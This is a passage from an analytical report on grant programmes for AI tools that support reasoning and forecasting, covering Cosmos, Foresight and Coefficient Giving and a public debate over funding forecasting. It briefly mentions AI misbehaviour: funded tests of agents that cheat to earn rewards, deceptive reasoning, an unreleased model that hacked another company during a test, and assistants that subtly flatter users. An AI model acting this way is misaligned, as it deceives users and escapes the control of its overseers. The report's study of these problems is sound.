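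Two other projects at the demo day came from the general track. Rhea Karty's Replication Radar looks for whole fields of research that may rest on unreliable studies. It maps papers and searches for warning signs, such as small samples, groups of authors who mostly cite one another, and retracted papers that others still rely on. Using only data from before psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers found that many well-known results could not be replicated, the tool detected most of the papers involved.

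This is a sensible test, because it imitates the position of someone who doesn't yet know which studies will fail. But a tool that flagged every psychology paper would also have detected all the failures, so the tool's value depends on how many sound papers it flagged, and Cosmos's account doesn't include that number. Karty also knew how the crisis had turned out when choosing the warning signs. A prediction about a field whose problems are not yet known would be stronger evidence.

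The other general project, by Hunar Batra, compared the internal activity of ordinary language models with that of models trained to reason. The reasoning models moved between more distinct internal states, which corresponded to stages such as planning and checking. When Batra steered ordinary models towards those states, a small Qwen model solved 60% of the hard problems it had previously failed, and a Llama model solved 46%. This is a substantial technical result, but it concerns how machines reason and is only distantly related to helping people reason.

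### Sophron Research

Paul de Font-Reaulx, one of the three researchers behind DeliberationBench, recently co-founded Sophron Research, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Cosmos reports that the grant work inspired it.

Several funders share the credit for Sophron. An October 2025 CV (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) lists the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship, where the work focused on behavioural tests for leading AI models. It also lists $44,770 from Open Philanthropy and $23,900 from Longview Philanthropy to buy time away from teaching for research on AI. Each grant was more than twice the usual Cosmos maximum. The two grants had other purposes, but they helped to support the career that led to Sophron.

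The founder's motives also differ somewhat from those of Cosmos and FIRE, whose grant for open inquiry evidently attracted someone concerned about catastrophic risk. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Paul de Font-Reaulx*, he says he has long believed that human-level AI would pose an existential risk and has recently come to expect it sooner.

Sophron may work on making DeliberationBench cheap enough to use regularly. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose that AI companies include its results in the reports they publish with new models. The three plan to build simulated users to stand in for people in a first test of each model. A human experiment would follow only if the simulation produced an unusual result.

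This would save a lot of money, but simulated users based on how people responded to earlier models might not react to a new form of persuasion. The test could then miss the models that most needed a human experiment. Occasional human trials of models that had passed the simulation would show how often the simulation missed a problem.

The team also has to assume that people in a second random sample of the public would have changed their minds in much the same way as those in the first. If participants' opinions shifted in different directions in two deliberative polls on the same proposals, neither poll would be a good standard for judging a chatbot. A model might also shift people's opinions in the same direction as a poll by giving them bad arguments. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leaves people with true beliefs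 and presents different viewpoints fairly.

### Open inquiry and personal autonomy

McCord, FIRE's president Greg Lukianoff and the Oxford researcher Philipp Koralus explained the programme in *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?* (Reason, 2025). They estimated that AI already guides about a fifth of people's waking hours. They describe one future in which AI becomes a "shadow censor", with hidden ranking rules and companies' fear of lawsuits keeping controversial ideas out of sight, and another in which it raises counterarguments and prompts people to check the evidence.

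Their case draws on three principles from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, which the essay calls "Mill's Trident". Everyone makes mistakes, including authorities, so nobody should have the power to settle a question for good. Ideas improve when people argue strongly against them. Even a true belief loses its force if people never re-examine it. These principles are reasons to protect argument even when an AI system already has the right answer.

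The essay describes a child with asthma who might benefit from a drug that regulators have approved only for another condition. An AI search might list only approved treatments, so the family would never hear of the drug. The example is persuasive partly because the reader knows that the drug could work. A real parent wouldn't know this, and the rule that hides this drug may also hide many useless or dangerous ones. A better tool would show both approved and off-label treatments, with the evidence for each. This is compatible with Mill's principles, but somebody would have to judge the quality of the evidence.

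Cosmos's second concern is autonomy, by which it means people's capacity to form their own judgements and decide how to live. *Cosmos Grants are back!*, its June 2026 call, argued that writing and printing took over some mental work but left people to do the judging, while AI tempts them to hand that over too. The risk exists even if the AI is accurate and nobody is censoring anything.

These reasons lead funders to choose different projects than they would if they aimed to prevent a catastrophe through better reasoning. A funder with that aim might start by giving accurate forecasts to the ministers and company heads whose mistakes could be disastrous. Cosmos and FIRE mostly back tools for ordinary readers, writers and researchers. They describe none of the 41 truth-seeking projects in the first two groups as a forecasting tool. One of the 33 projects in 2026 tests whether the evidence an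 AI forecaster retrieves improves its forecasts.

The grants have funded several projects that monitor AI companies. TruthLens compares different models' answers to look for censorship, the Free Speech Ledger tracks how models handle lawful but contested speech, and the Anti Lethe Machine records how models' answers change over time. The grants also support AI tools that argue with the user or ask questions instead of answering them.

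The standard of success also differs between funders. A claim checker that gave everyone the right answer would satisfy a funder who mainly wanted accurate beliefs, but Cosmos might consider it a failure if people stopped checking claims themselves. To measure this, a researcher could let people use a tool for a month, take it away, and test whether they reasoned better or worse than before. Priori, a funded tool, gives users controls for the hidden choices in an AI answer, such as its tone and assumed values. Its developer is studying its effects on autonomy with another grantee, Cathy Fang.

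In practice, this work overlaps a lot with AI safety. The first cohort included a test of whether AI agents cheat to earn rewards and a tool for detecting deceptive reasoning. Cosmos's Institute for Decentralized AI was one of 11 grantees that shared more than $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

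The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on competition between models. McCord, Lukianoff and Koralus accept that publishing a model's internal settings is not enough, because few people can afford to train a rival. They want users to be able to compare models side by side and switch freely, which would make each model's mistakes easier to notice. But comparing models exposes their mistakes only if they make different ones. The six models in the DeliberationBench experiment influenced people in much the same way, and Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which political biases were highly correlated across models. Someone who gets the same answer from three models may therefore have learned little more than from asking one.

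### The case for and against very small grants

A $10,000 grant is arguably too small to change much. Over 90 days it comes to about $3,300 a month, which is not enough for most software engineers to leave a job. The people who accept it therefore usually have a salary, a university place or savings, and many could have built a prototype without it.

Cosmos modelled its programme on Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's fast grants programme. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tyler Cowen's Free Market Think Tank Takes Innovative Approach to Tech Grants* quotes Bogdonoff, one of Cowen's early grantees, as saying of $10,000, "It's not a make-or-break amount". Bogdonoff cared more about meeting the people around Cowen.

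Small grants also cover building a tool but not testing whether it works. DeliberationBench, the most careful experiment among the truth-seeking projects described here, recruited 4,088 people. If each spent 15 minutes at $12 an hour, their pay alone would have been about $12,300, more than the usual maximum grant. The team had other funders, but a grantee with only the Cosmos money would have had to run a much smaller study.

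Applying also takes time. If 300 people applied for the first 27 grants and each spent five hours on it, their time would be worth $75,000 at $50 an hour, or 28% of the maximum cash the winners could have received. A short form reduces this loss, and some applicants will have used the time to improve their plans, but the loss is much larger relative to the money awarded than it would be for a few big grants.

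Cosmos has answered most of this criticism when explaining its approach. It funds projects that are too early or move too fast for ordinary research funders and that companies have no commercial reason to support. It decides quickly and requires no credentials and little paperwork, so that people will try ideas they might otherwise drop. It also offers introductions, events and a chance of further funding, which fits Bogdonoff's view that access was worth more than the cash.

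This is a good argument for using small grants to discover people. With $1 million, a funder can give $10,000 each to 100 people or $100,000 each to ten teams. Funding 100 people makes sense when applications don't show who will do well, as long as the funder then gives more to those who do. Cosmos has done some of this follow-up funding. Priori's developer received a Cosmos fellowship, and Duderstadt and Batra won second grants. But a second small grant is still too small to pay for a large experiment.

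Besides Sophron and Wondering, Cosmos lists among its results papers at major conferences and work that researchers have used in medical trials. These are real achievements, but Cosmos chose which ones to highlight. It has funded more than 150 projects since 2024, according to Cosmos Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the highlights don't show what happened to the typical one. A list of every prototype still in use a year later would be more informative. So would a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a grant, because it would show how many of them built their projects anyway.

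### Foresight's call on research and forecasting

The Foresight Institute has offered grants large enough to pay for longer projects and proper tests. Its earlier call, *Automating Research and Forecasting*, offered grants that typically ranged from $10,000 to more than $300,000. Foresight put its total funding at $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year. Only part of that can have gone to tools for human reasoning, because the call also covered the automation of laboratory science. Applicants had four deadlines a year and could expect a decision within eight weeks of each. Larger projects might receive their money in stages that depended on progress.

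Half of the call was about open-source AI research assistants that could read papers, suggest hypotheses and run experiments. The other half was about forecasting. Foresight argued that people cannot keep forecasts up to date for every important technology, or work out how each might affect the others, while AI systems could do both around the clock. It wanted systems that write many forecasting questions and later look up the answers. It also wanted tests on historical data, and records that let an institution trace where a forecast came from. In 2024, Finnveden had recommended the question-writing systems and the tests on historical data.

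Foresight lists five examples of earlier projects. One built an open-source assistant for human forecasters, and another tested whether debate between different AI assistants makes their forecasts more accurate. A third used language models to estimate how reliable scientific findings are. A fourth project automated parts of AI safety research, and a fifth explored links between AI safety and neurotechnology.

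The named grantees are Lovkush Agarwal of the University of Cambridge and Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus. The call does not match them to projects or report any results. The debate experiment is the easiest of the five to judge, because a researcher can compare Brier scores with and without the debate on the same questions. The diversity that Foresight mentions is important because assistants that all run on the same model may repeat one another's mistakes.

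### The AI nodes in San Francisco and Berlin

In 2026 the Foresight Institute invited applications to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, shared workplaces in San Francisco and Berlin. The programme offers grants, office space and computing power, in any combination. Grants usually range from $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work at a node in person, but it will consider funding-only applications in exceptional cases.

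Foresight's main argument for the nodes is that AI is concentrating computing power, talent and decisions in too few hands. If one company, government or model oversees everything, its mistakes affect everyone and nobody else can correct them. Foresight therefore wants communities to own some of the computing equipment they use, and groups of people and AI systems to monitor one another. It also requires grantees to publish their code, data and results openly.

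Foresight Institute's new call, the *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, places the topics closest to AI for epistemics under coordination and accountability, which it divides into three areas. It has no separate heading for forecasting.

The first includes tools that help large groups deliberate and decide. Foresight is interested in letting people and AI agents cooperate by agreeing on boundaries that everyone respects, without first combining all their preferences into one list. For example, two companies whose AI agents share a computer system might never agree on whose goals matter more, but they could agree that neither agent may read the other company's private files. A clear boundary may also be a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without much discussion because it stands out. OpenAI's grant teams, by contrast, had mostly tried to combine people's opinions into shared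 rules.

The second area is when people should keep control of a decision. Foresight gives three cases: when human control improves the result, when people have a right to decide even if the result is somewhat worse, and when they could never take back control once they gave it up. Outside these cases, Foresight thinks human control may waste the benefits of AI or become "oversight theatre", in which a person approves everything without really checking. Cosmos starts from the view that human judgement is worth protecting, whereas Foresight wants researchers to find out where it helps. A study could compare the errors of an AI system alone, a person alone, and a person who can overrule the system, although this would test only whether human control improves the result.

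The third area is insurance for AI companies. An insurer that expects a 1% chance of a $100 million loss each year needs to charge at least $1 million a year to break even. The premium is in effect a forecast, and the insurer loses money if it is too optimistic. Premiums could give the public an estimate of risk from outside the companies and the government. Foresight acknowledges that the worst disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay, and that insurers would need a way to learn about a company's near-misses without exposing its secrets.

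Foresight argues that an independent source of information is needed, and cites two events from the summer of 2026. An unreleased model hacked into another company during a test, and no rule required an incident report. The US Commerce Department also placed export controls on two models with little notice, so researchers lost access to them. Both events illustrate how much depends on a few organisations, although they don't show that a decentralised system would have handled either one better.

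Foresight accepts that decentralised systems have complex failures of their own, and that tools for cooperation can also help people or AI agents collude. Open publication makes the problem harder, because people who want to manipulate others can copy the tools too. The nodes are also less decentralised than the argument suggests. Requiring people to work in San Francisco or Berlin favours those who already live there or can afford to move, whereas Cosmos's 2026 grantees include people in Abuja, Busan, New Delhi and San José, Costa Rica.

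Unlike Cosmos, Foresight scores every application on how much the project would reduce existential risk from AI, and it favours work that can produce results within one to three years. Applications closed on 31 October 2026. Foresight expects its review to take about three months, so it should choose the first projects around the end of January 2027.

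## Winter 2025 to spring 2026: Coefficient Giving's call and the closing of its Forecasting Fund

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's forecasting team invited proposals for using AI in forecasting and in what it called sound reasoning. Coefficient Giving planned to award $8 million to $10 million, several times as much as OpenAI, the Future of Life Foundation or the Cosmos Institute had put into a single programme. Nineteen days after the deadline, it announced that it was winding down the fund that ran the call.

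### The terms

Grants would typically be $100,000 to $1 million and last six months to two years. If they averaged $500,000, the budget would cover 16 to 20 of them. Even a $100,000 grant could fund a proper test of a tool, since paying participants in an experiment as large as DeliberationBench would use only about an eighth of it.

Coefficient Giving asked applicants for a project description of up to 300 words and suggested spending no more than four hours on the form. Staff would then work out a full plan and budget with the most promising applicants. People could apply from any country and did not need academic credentials, but companies and individuals had to meet a higher standard than nonprofits.

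Reviewers would consider how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could improve decisions with a large effect on many people. A realistic budget, relevant expertise or a record of building popular apps would count towards the chance of success. Applicants could strengthen the case for impact by showing that senior decision-makers wanted the tool, or that it would help with global catastrophic risks, such as an engineered pandemic, but Coefficient Giving told them they could win funding without either.

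Coefficient Giving reasoned that methods for improving decisions in one field would often work in another, and it hoped to hear from weather forecasters, supply-chain experts and people who had worked on wikis or fact-checking sites. This kept the call open to newcomers, but it also meant the funder could back well-made tools that no official had asked for. Critics of forecasting soon made a similar complaint.

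Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto wrote most of the call, with substantial input from Finnveden, whose 2024 essays had made the case for this kind of work. They also thanked Cotton-Barratt, Ezra Karger of ForecastBench, and Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Some of the advice therefore came from an organisation that Coefficient Giving already funded.

Coefficient Giving was more confident about forecasting than about sound reasoning and expected to fund more forecasting projects, although it said this might change. It acknowledged that some of the best reasoning projects might look nothing like its examples. It was probably more confident about forecasting partly because anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known, and there is no equally simple way to score an argument.

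### Forecasts that people can act on

Coefficient Giving wanted forecasts that were both accurate and relevant. An accurate forecaster must be well calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and must also give high probabilities to the things that actually happen. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

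Some of the example projects were meant mainly to improve accuracy, such as AI forecasters and programs that generate large sets of questions for training and testing them. Others would give a fuller picture of the future than a single probability. For instance, a scenario planner would take a user's description of a possible future and suggest events that might happen along the way. It might also simulate the scenario as a war game, though the funder doubted that AI at the time could do this coherently.

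Another group of tools would connect forecasts to decisions. One tool would explain the reasoning behind a forecast in terms that suit the reader, since a good track record is often not enough to persuade an official. A second would break a vague question into parts that people can forecast. If a minister asks whether a new reporting rule will make AI safer, the tool could turn this into questions about how many serious incidents companies will report within a month and how many releases they will delay as a result.

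Coefficient Giving also favoured conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Its example was forecasting emissions under a carbon tax. These forecasts are closer to what a decision-maker needs, but they can mislead even when they are accurate.

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule for AI laboratories, and next year is equally likely to be dangerous or calm. The government passes the rule in 80% of dangerous years and 20% of calm ones. In either kind of year, the rule cuts the chance of a serious accident by a quarter.

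| | Chance of an accident without the rule | Chance of an accident with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous year | 40% | 30% |
| Calm year | 8% | 6% |
| Correct conditional forecast | 14.4% | 25.2% |

The conditional forecast is higher with the rule because governments mostly pass it in dangerous years. An official who mistook the difference for the rule's effect would reject a rule that prevents a quarter of accidents. Forecasters can avoid the problem by estimating the rule's effect with the level of danger held fixed, but they have to know that the official is asking for this.

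Coefficient Giving mainly wanted new benchmarks that measured relevance. Anyone proposing another accuracy test would have to explain how it would improve on ForecastBench, the Metaculus tournaments and similar tests.

### Testing how models reason

For reasoning, Coefficient Giving wanted both tools such as claim checkers and research into when AI models reason well. It listed several properties that researchers might test. The failures in the last column are hypothetical.

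| Property | What a researcher would test | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Whether a model detects false claims in a text written to mislead | It repeats an invented statistic from a lobbyist's report |
| Calibration | Whether its confidence matches its accuracy | Only 60% of its "90% certain" answers are right |
| Explanation | Whether the reason it gives really affected its answer | It cites low income when rejecting a loan, but still rejects the loan when the income doubles |
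| Self-awareness | Whether it can predict its own biases | It rates itself neutral on a subject where its answers favour one party |
| Resistance to framing | Whether loaded wording changes its answer | It supports a "contribution" but opposes an identical "tax" |
| Logical consistency | Whether its answers fit together | It gives a recession a 20% chance, and a recession with a bank failure 30% |
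| Handling of debate | Whether it responds sensibly to counterarguments | It abandons a correct answer as soon as the user objects |

In the explanation test, the model answers first and explains afterwards, whereas Occhipinti's research on unfaithful reasoning looked at the steps a model writes before it answers. The researcher then changes the factor given in the explanation and asks again. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was probably not the real reason, although the model may have had other sufficient reasons that it left out.

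Coefficient Giving preferred projects that would publish their results on an accessible website and keep adding new models. It hoped that public comparisons would start a "race to the top", in which AI developers would compete to improve their models' reasoning.

### What AI companies would fix themselves

Coefficient Giving made a safety case for the call similar to Finnveden's, arguing that better forecasts and reasoning tools might prevent some of the mistakes people make when AI forces them to decide quickly. It had in mind politicians, senior officials, and the scientists and executives who develop dangerous technologies.

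Coefficient Giving did not want to pay for improvements that AI companies would make anyway. It expected them to build capable general assistants that could search, use a browser and learn new tasks. It also expected them to reduce obvious factual errors, because customers notice these. For example, mature research assistants would mostly stop inventing academic papers and court cases.

It was more worried about subtle errors and biases that do a company no commercial harm. A lawyer who cites an invented case in court will find out and may switch to another product. But if the assistant slightly overrates every argument the lawyer already likes, the lawyer may never notice. Mild flattery can even increase customer satisfaction, so market pressure may make it worse. This is a good reason for a charity to pay for tests of flattery, because companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem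 once a public ranking shows which models flatter people most.

The case for funding more accurate AI forecasters was weaker. Coefficient Giving thought general models might match superforecasters before 2030 even without special training or software for forecasting. If so, AI companies would supply accuracy by default. FRI reported statistical parity on its own benchmark in July 2026, five months after the call closed. A two-year grant for a more accurate forecaster could easily have produced one that general models had already overtaken. Tools for choosing questions and explaining forecasts had a better chance of remaining useful, because people still need to ask the right question when models are more accurate.

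### Would the grants speed up AI?

Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the call might speed up AI development and so increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Grantees might produce useful training data, or encourage developers to chase higher benchmark scores. It still expected the overall effect to be positive. It argued that the sums were modest, that the projects concerned particular uses of AI instead of fundamental improvements to models, and that the call avoided rewarding agentic or deceptive abilities. It also thought the work would make models more transparent, better calibrated and more truthful.

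The argument about scale is strong. If AI companies together spent $100 billion a year on developing models, they would spend $10 million every 53 minutes. If the grants advanced AI as efficiently as company spending does, they would bring future systems forward by less than an hour.

A grant can have more influence than its size suggests, because anyone can copy a dataset or training method it funds. Even so, if every company adopted a method that made AI progress 0.1% faster for a year, progress would be only about nine hours ahead. Having a reasoning tool even a few weeks earlier at a critical time could easily be worth more than that.

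The funder hoped that small grants for public tests would change what the largest AI companies trained their models to do. It can't rely too heavily on this argument, because a cheap benchmark could also start a race to make models more capable instead of more truthful. The effect depends on what the test rewards, so the choice of projects matters more than the size of the budget.

The claim that the projects were only about particular uses is less convincing. Coefficient Giving wanted large sets of forecasting questions partly to help train AI forecasters, and a model that learns to predict events may also become better at planning. The evidence so far suggests that forecasting projects have mostly benefited from general progress in AI, and they have not been shown to cause it. In the data Coefficient Giving cited, forecasting accuracy improved as developers used more computing power to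 train general models.

Excluding agents is also difficult, because an agent has to predict the results of its actions, and someone could connect a good forecaster to an agent that the funder would never have supported. Misleading texts collected to test whether models can detect deception could also be used to teach a model to deceive. These risks are smallest for projects such as calibration tests and argument mappers, and largest for anything that produces training data. The funder's reply is persuasive overall for a $10 million programme, but the funder would need a new argument for one 50 times as large.

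### From the deadline to the closure

Coefficient Giving had expected its forecasting team to spend most of its grantmaking time on the call. Events then moved quickly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | Cut-off for the first round of reviews |
| 30 January 2026 | Earliest closing date, which Coefficient Giving later extended |
| 6 February 2026 | Final deadline |
| 25 February 2026 | Coefficient Giving announces that it is winding down the Forecasting Fund |
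| 30 March 2026 | The fund becomes inactive |

Coefficient Giving said in its February announcement that it would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer than planned. It had already contacted every applicant about the review. It had originally aimed to reply within six to eight weeks, so people who applied on the last day could expect an answer between 20 March and 3 April, around when the fund closed.

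These applicants lost much less than the people who prepared entries for the Future Fund's prize, since they had mostly written short proposals. But their experience shows another risk, that a funder with plenty of money may change its priorities while still reading the applications.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a list of the winners or said how many there were. Its monthly updates on the EA Forum describe other calls in some detail. One call, for organisations that help people into high-impact careers, attracted so many good applications that Coefficient Giving awarded about $13 million to 28 groups, far more than planned. Without similar details for the forecasting call, outsiders can't tell how the money was divided between forecasting and reasoning, or whether any project has delivered anything.

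### Possible reasons for closing

Coefficient Giving has not publicly explained why it closed the fund. It gives the closing date in a record that it is keeping online until the end of 2026, and says there that key forecasting grants continue through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Its other statements suggest possible reasons, but any link to the closure is speculation.

Staff time is the most likely explanation. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published two weeks after the announcement, Alexander Berger described grantmakers' time as scarce and hoped that some teams would help create organisations that could use much more money. A call for projects of $100,000 to $1 million needs a lot of staff time for each dollar it awards, and a team may prefer to spend the same weeks on one $20 million grant.

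Berger had also come to expect faster AI progress. According to the letter, new models were reaching benchmarks much sooner than most superforecasters and subject experts had predicted, and the experts had recently been more accurate than the superforecasters. These errors might have made human forecasting look less valuable, but they could equally have been a reason to fund better forecasting, since they concerned the subject that mattered most to the fund. The letter's passages on AI progress and staff time do not mention the fund.

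A lack of money was probably not the problem. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The whole forecasting call would have cost about 1% of that 2026 total. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work.

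### What replaced the fund

Forecasting projects can still get money from Coefficient Giving, but they no longer have a dedicated fund and must compete with other work, such as AI safety research. According to a commenter on the EA Forum, the Forecasting Fund awarded $15.9 million in 2025. The commenter expected its closing to improve forecasting grants, because staff would presumably judge them by the same standards as everything else in the new fund. That is plausible for forecasts about AI, but a tool that improves public debate in general might do worse, because its connection to AI risk is harder to show.

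Coefficient Giving still offered funding in the broader field. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a March 2026 notice from a population research centre at the University of Washington, described the funder's open call for courses, fellowships, conferences and similar events. Eligible subjects included both AI for epistemics and forecasting.

Coefficient Giving has also increased its support for public information about AI. It renewed its funding for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, about seven times the upper end of the budget for the forecasting call. The grant covers data, benchmarks and research on the economics of AI, and Coefficient Giving values Epoch as a public source of facts about where AI is heading. The closure of the Forecasting Fund is therefore weak evidence of whether the funder still thinks better information leads to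 better decisions. The funder may have preferred to buy that information from a large organisation with an established team.

### The case against funding forecasting

A public argument about whether forecasting had been worth the money soon followed the closure. In spring 2026, Marcus Abramovitch posted *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* on the EA Forum and LessWrong. Abramovitch had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year and had won tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket. That record gives him more status if people admire forecasting, so he was arguing against his own interest.

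Abramovitch claimed that funders associated with effective altruism had spent close to $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving any decisions. He contrasted this with campaigns that had got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and with the Against Malaria Foundation, which he credited with saving about 200,000 lives. Some funders defend risky grants as hits-based giving, in which a few great successes make up for many failures. Abramovitch replied that this approach requires a funder to stop when the successes don't come.

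He thought forecasting had survived because the community enjoyed it. He saw it as a game in which people could prove they were right and feel they were improving the world while moving a market from 57% to 53%. He compared it to cryptocurrency, whose supporters also started with a tool and then looked for problems it could solve.

The $100 million figure is uncertain. The Open Philanthropy forecasting grants described in earlier sections total about $29 million. That list is incomplete, and Abramovitch also counted other funders and investments in companies such as Manifold, but he did not publish a breakdown. The Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, denied his claim that it had received millions in funding. He accepted the correction and said he had relied on totals in Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets. The Future Fund reported $2 million for launching the centre in 2022, but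 the fund collapsed later that year and may not have paid the full amount.

His main argument would hold even if the total were much lower, since $30 million with no results would also be a poor return. But he inferred a lack of results mostly from not having seen any, which is a problem because the effects of forecasts are harder to count than hens or malaria cases. A minister who drops a bad policy after reading a forecast leaves much less evidence, and may prefer that nobody knows.

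Abramovitch also argued that if forecasts were useful enough, more money would go directly to forecasting teams. Other commenters pointed out that some institutions would benefit from forecasts but are not allowed to spend money on them, and that markets tend to underfund research that everyone can use for free. These are good explanations for only part of the funding gap, since banks and large companies are free to buy forecasts. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which has made forecasting grants, also thought that good forecasters would earn much more if their skill were as valuable as supporters believe.

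### Rosenberg's reply

Josh Rosenberg co-founded FRI with Tetlock and others, and FRI has received more of the forecasting money described here than any other organisation. He disclosed this conflict of interest in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop* (2026), a reply he described as personal and preliminary. He shared many of Abramovitch's concerns but thought FRI's research had already influenced important decisions.

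| Influence that Rosenberg described | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| AI companies' policies on what safeguards more capable models need | Very little, because the details are confidential |
| Interest from senior US national security officials in ForecastBench | The benchmark is public, but the officials' response is not |
| Coefficient Giving's decision to call for better AI benchmarks | The public text of that call cites FRI's research |
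| Reports for policymakers, including the International AI Safety Report and the AI Index | The citations |

Rosenberg's best example is the benchmark call. Forecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risk had predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. FRI also found that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. Rosenberg said Coefficient Giving had told FRI that these findings contributed to its decision to fund better tests.

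This is a specific decision with a documented connection to forecasting, which Abramovitch thought no one could produce. It is still a modest success, because the decision-maker was FRI's own main funder and Rosenberg said only that the tournament had partly inspired the decision. If this was the call that later funded AI forecasting benchmarks, FRI and Metaculus were among the beneficiaries. Showing that the decision was better would also require evidence that the new benchmarks were more useful than what the money would otherwise have funded.

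Confidentiality makes the other examples hard to judge. An AI company may not want to reveal that outsiders changed its safety policy, and an intelligence official may not be allowed to disclose similar influence. But an organisation with no influence could give the same explanation, so it isn't evidence of influence. Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and look at the details. Rosenberg later said that FRI mainly shared its case studies with funders and let them assess the value. This is reasonable for funders, but it doesn't help anyone else decide who is right.

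Rosenberg also objected to the comparison with hens and malaria nets. He thought think tanks and groups that publish public data, such as Our World in Data and Epoch AI, were a fairer comparison. Their benefits are spread thinly over many readers and are hard to measure. Governments and charities spend billions of dollars on AI policy, so he thought it sensible to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose views about AI deserve trust.

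The comparison explains why evidence of FRI's impact is scarce, but it doesn't show that the impact is large. Rosenberg himself said most evaluations of think tanks had disappointed him. Abramovitch accepted that such work is hard to measure, but wanted FRI to estimate how much a decision was worth and how much its research had changed the odds. Such an estimate would be rough, but others could at least challenge its assumptions.

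### When influence does harm

Even if forecasts change decisions, they may make them worse. One commenter complained that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 1%, which the commenter considered absurdly low, and worried that FRI's advice might have weakened AI companies' safety policies. The 1% was actually the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100, and their median for AI was 0.38%. Rosenberg replied that FRI's work with the companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and subject experts had so far broadly agreed. Agreement makes a forecast more credible, but both groups could still be wrong, and Rosenberg said elsewhere in his reply that both had often underestimated AI progress.

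Commenters also discussed forecasts about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. One suggested that sceptical forecasts had led animal welfare funders to move millions of dollars to better uses, such as campaigns against cages. Another doubted that the forecasts had pushed people in the right direction.

Some participants thought the benefit came mainly from preparing a forecast. The Founders Pledge employee had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed valued having to write precise questions, bring disagreements into the open and break an argument into steps, and saw accurate numbers as a side effect. The employee knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one. The employee's account agrees with Aguirre's experience at Metaculus and is an argument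 for funding tools that help people ask better questions over tools that make probabilities slightly more accurate.

A Swift Centre representative blamed the way funders had divided the money, saying that platforms and research had received too much and that hardly anyone had paid for work inside institutions. The centre said it was advising a British minister's team on a central policy and had worked with leading AI laboratories. It has a commercial interest in the argument about funding and, like FRI, could share few details. Still, it is hard to judge whether forecasting helps institutions if most grants did not fund attempts to use it there.

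The organiser of two annual surveys of AI forecasts said on LessWrong that they were meant to show how fast AI was advancing compared with people's expectations and to identify who predicted it best, not to guide any particular decision. The organiser was unsure how much good the surveys had done and called the choice to run the 2026 survey borderline, even though it took little time.

### Testing forecasts in real decisions

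An economist who collects forecasts of experimental results gave the clearest practical example in the debate. Researchers estimate the likely size of an effect before running an experiment, because smaller effects take more participants to detect. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100 people in each group, while 0.2 takes about 400. If experts forecast an effect of 0.2, a researcher who had planned for 0.4 can recruit more people or cancel the study before wasting money on it.

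The economist reported that averaging several people's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and that further adjustments cut the remaining error by about another 60%. Together, these would leave about 16% of the original error (0.4 × 0.4). Averaging even five forecasts gave much of the benefit. Abramovitch had suggested just asking three smart people what they think. The economist replied that this is also forecasting, and that people know how many to ask only because someone did the research.

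These results concern accuracy and experimental design, and they may not apply to government decisions. In fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, Scherer argues that what matters most is whether better prediction makes policy more effective. Research shows that policymakers often ignore predictions, so a more accurate method may not change their decisions.

Rosenberg expected AI to help by making good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. Policy researchers could ask exactly the question they cared about, upload confidential documents, and get a detailed explanation. This would remove some obstacles, since a public forecasting site can't use confidential information and may take weeks to attract enough forecasters. But it would not give officials a reason to listen to forecasts they find politically inconvenient.

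The economist was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Such a trial could give forecasts to some decision-makers but not others, then compare the two groups' choices and how well they turn out. It would also avoid much of the confidentiality problem, because researchers can publish average results without revealing who decided what. Rosenberg had promised that FRI would publish a fuller account of its impact, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

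## Summer and autumn 2026: a prize for AI-assisted investigations

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) announced the Epistemic Case Study Competition on 4 June 2026, with a deadline of 19 July (Sourbut and Jacobson, 2026, *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*). It offered prizes for methods of investigating a difficult question with AI and leaving a record that other people could check and extend. This was a more specific task than FLF had set a year earlier, when it paid 30 fellows to build reasoning tools.

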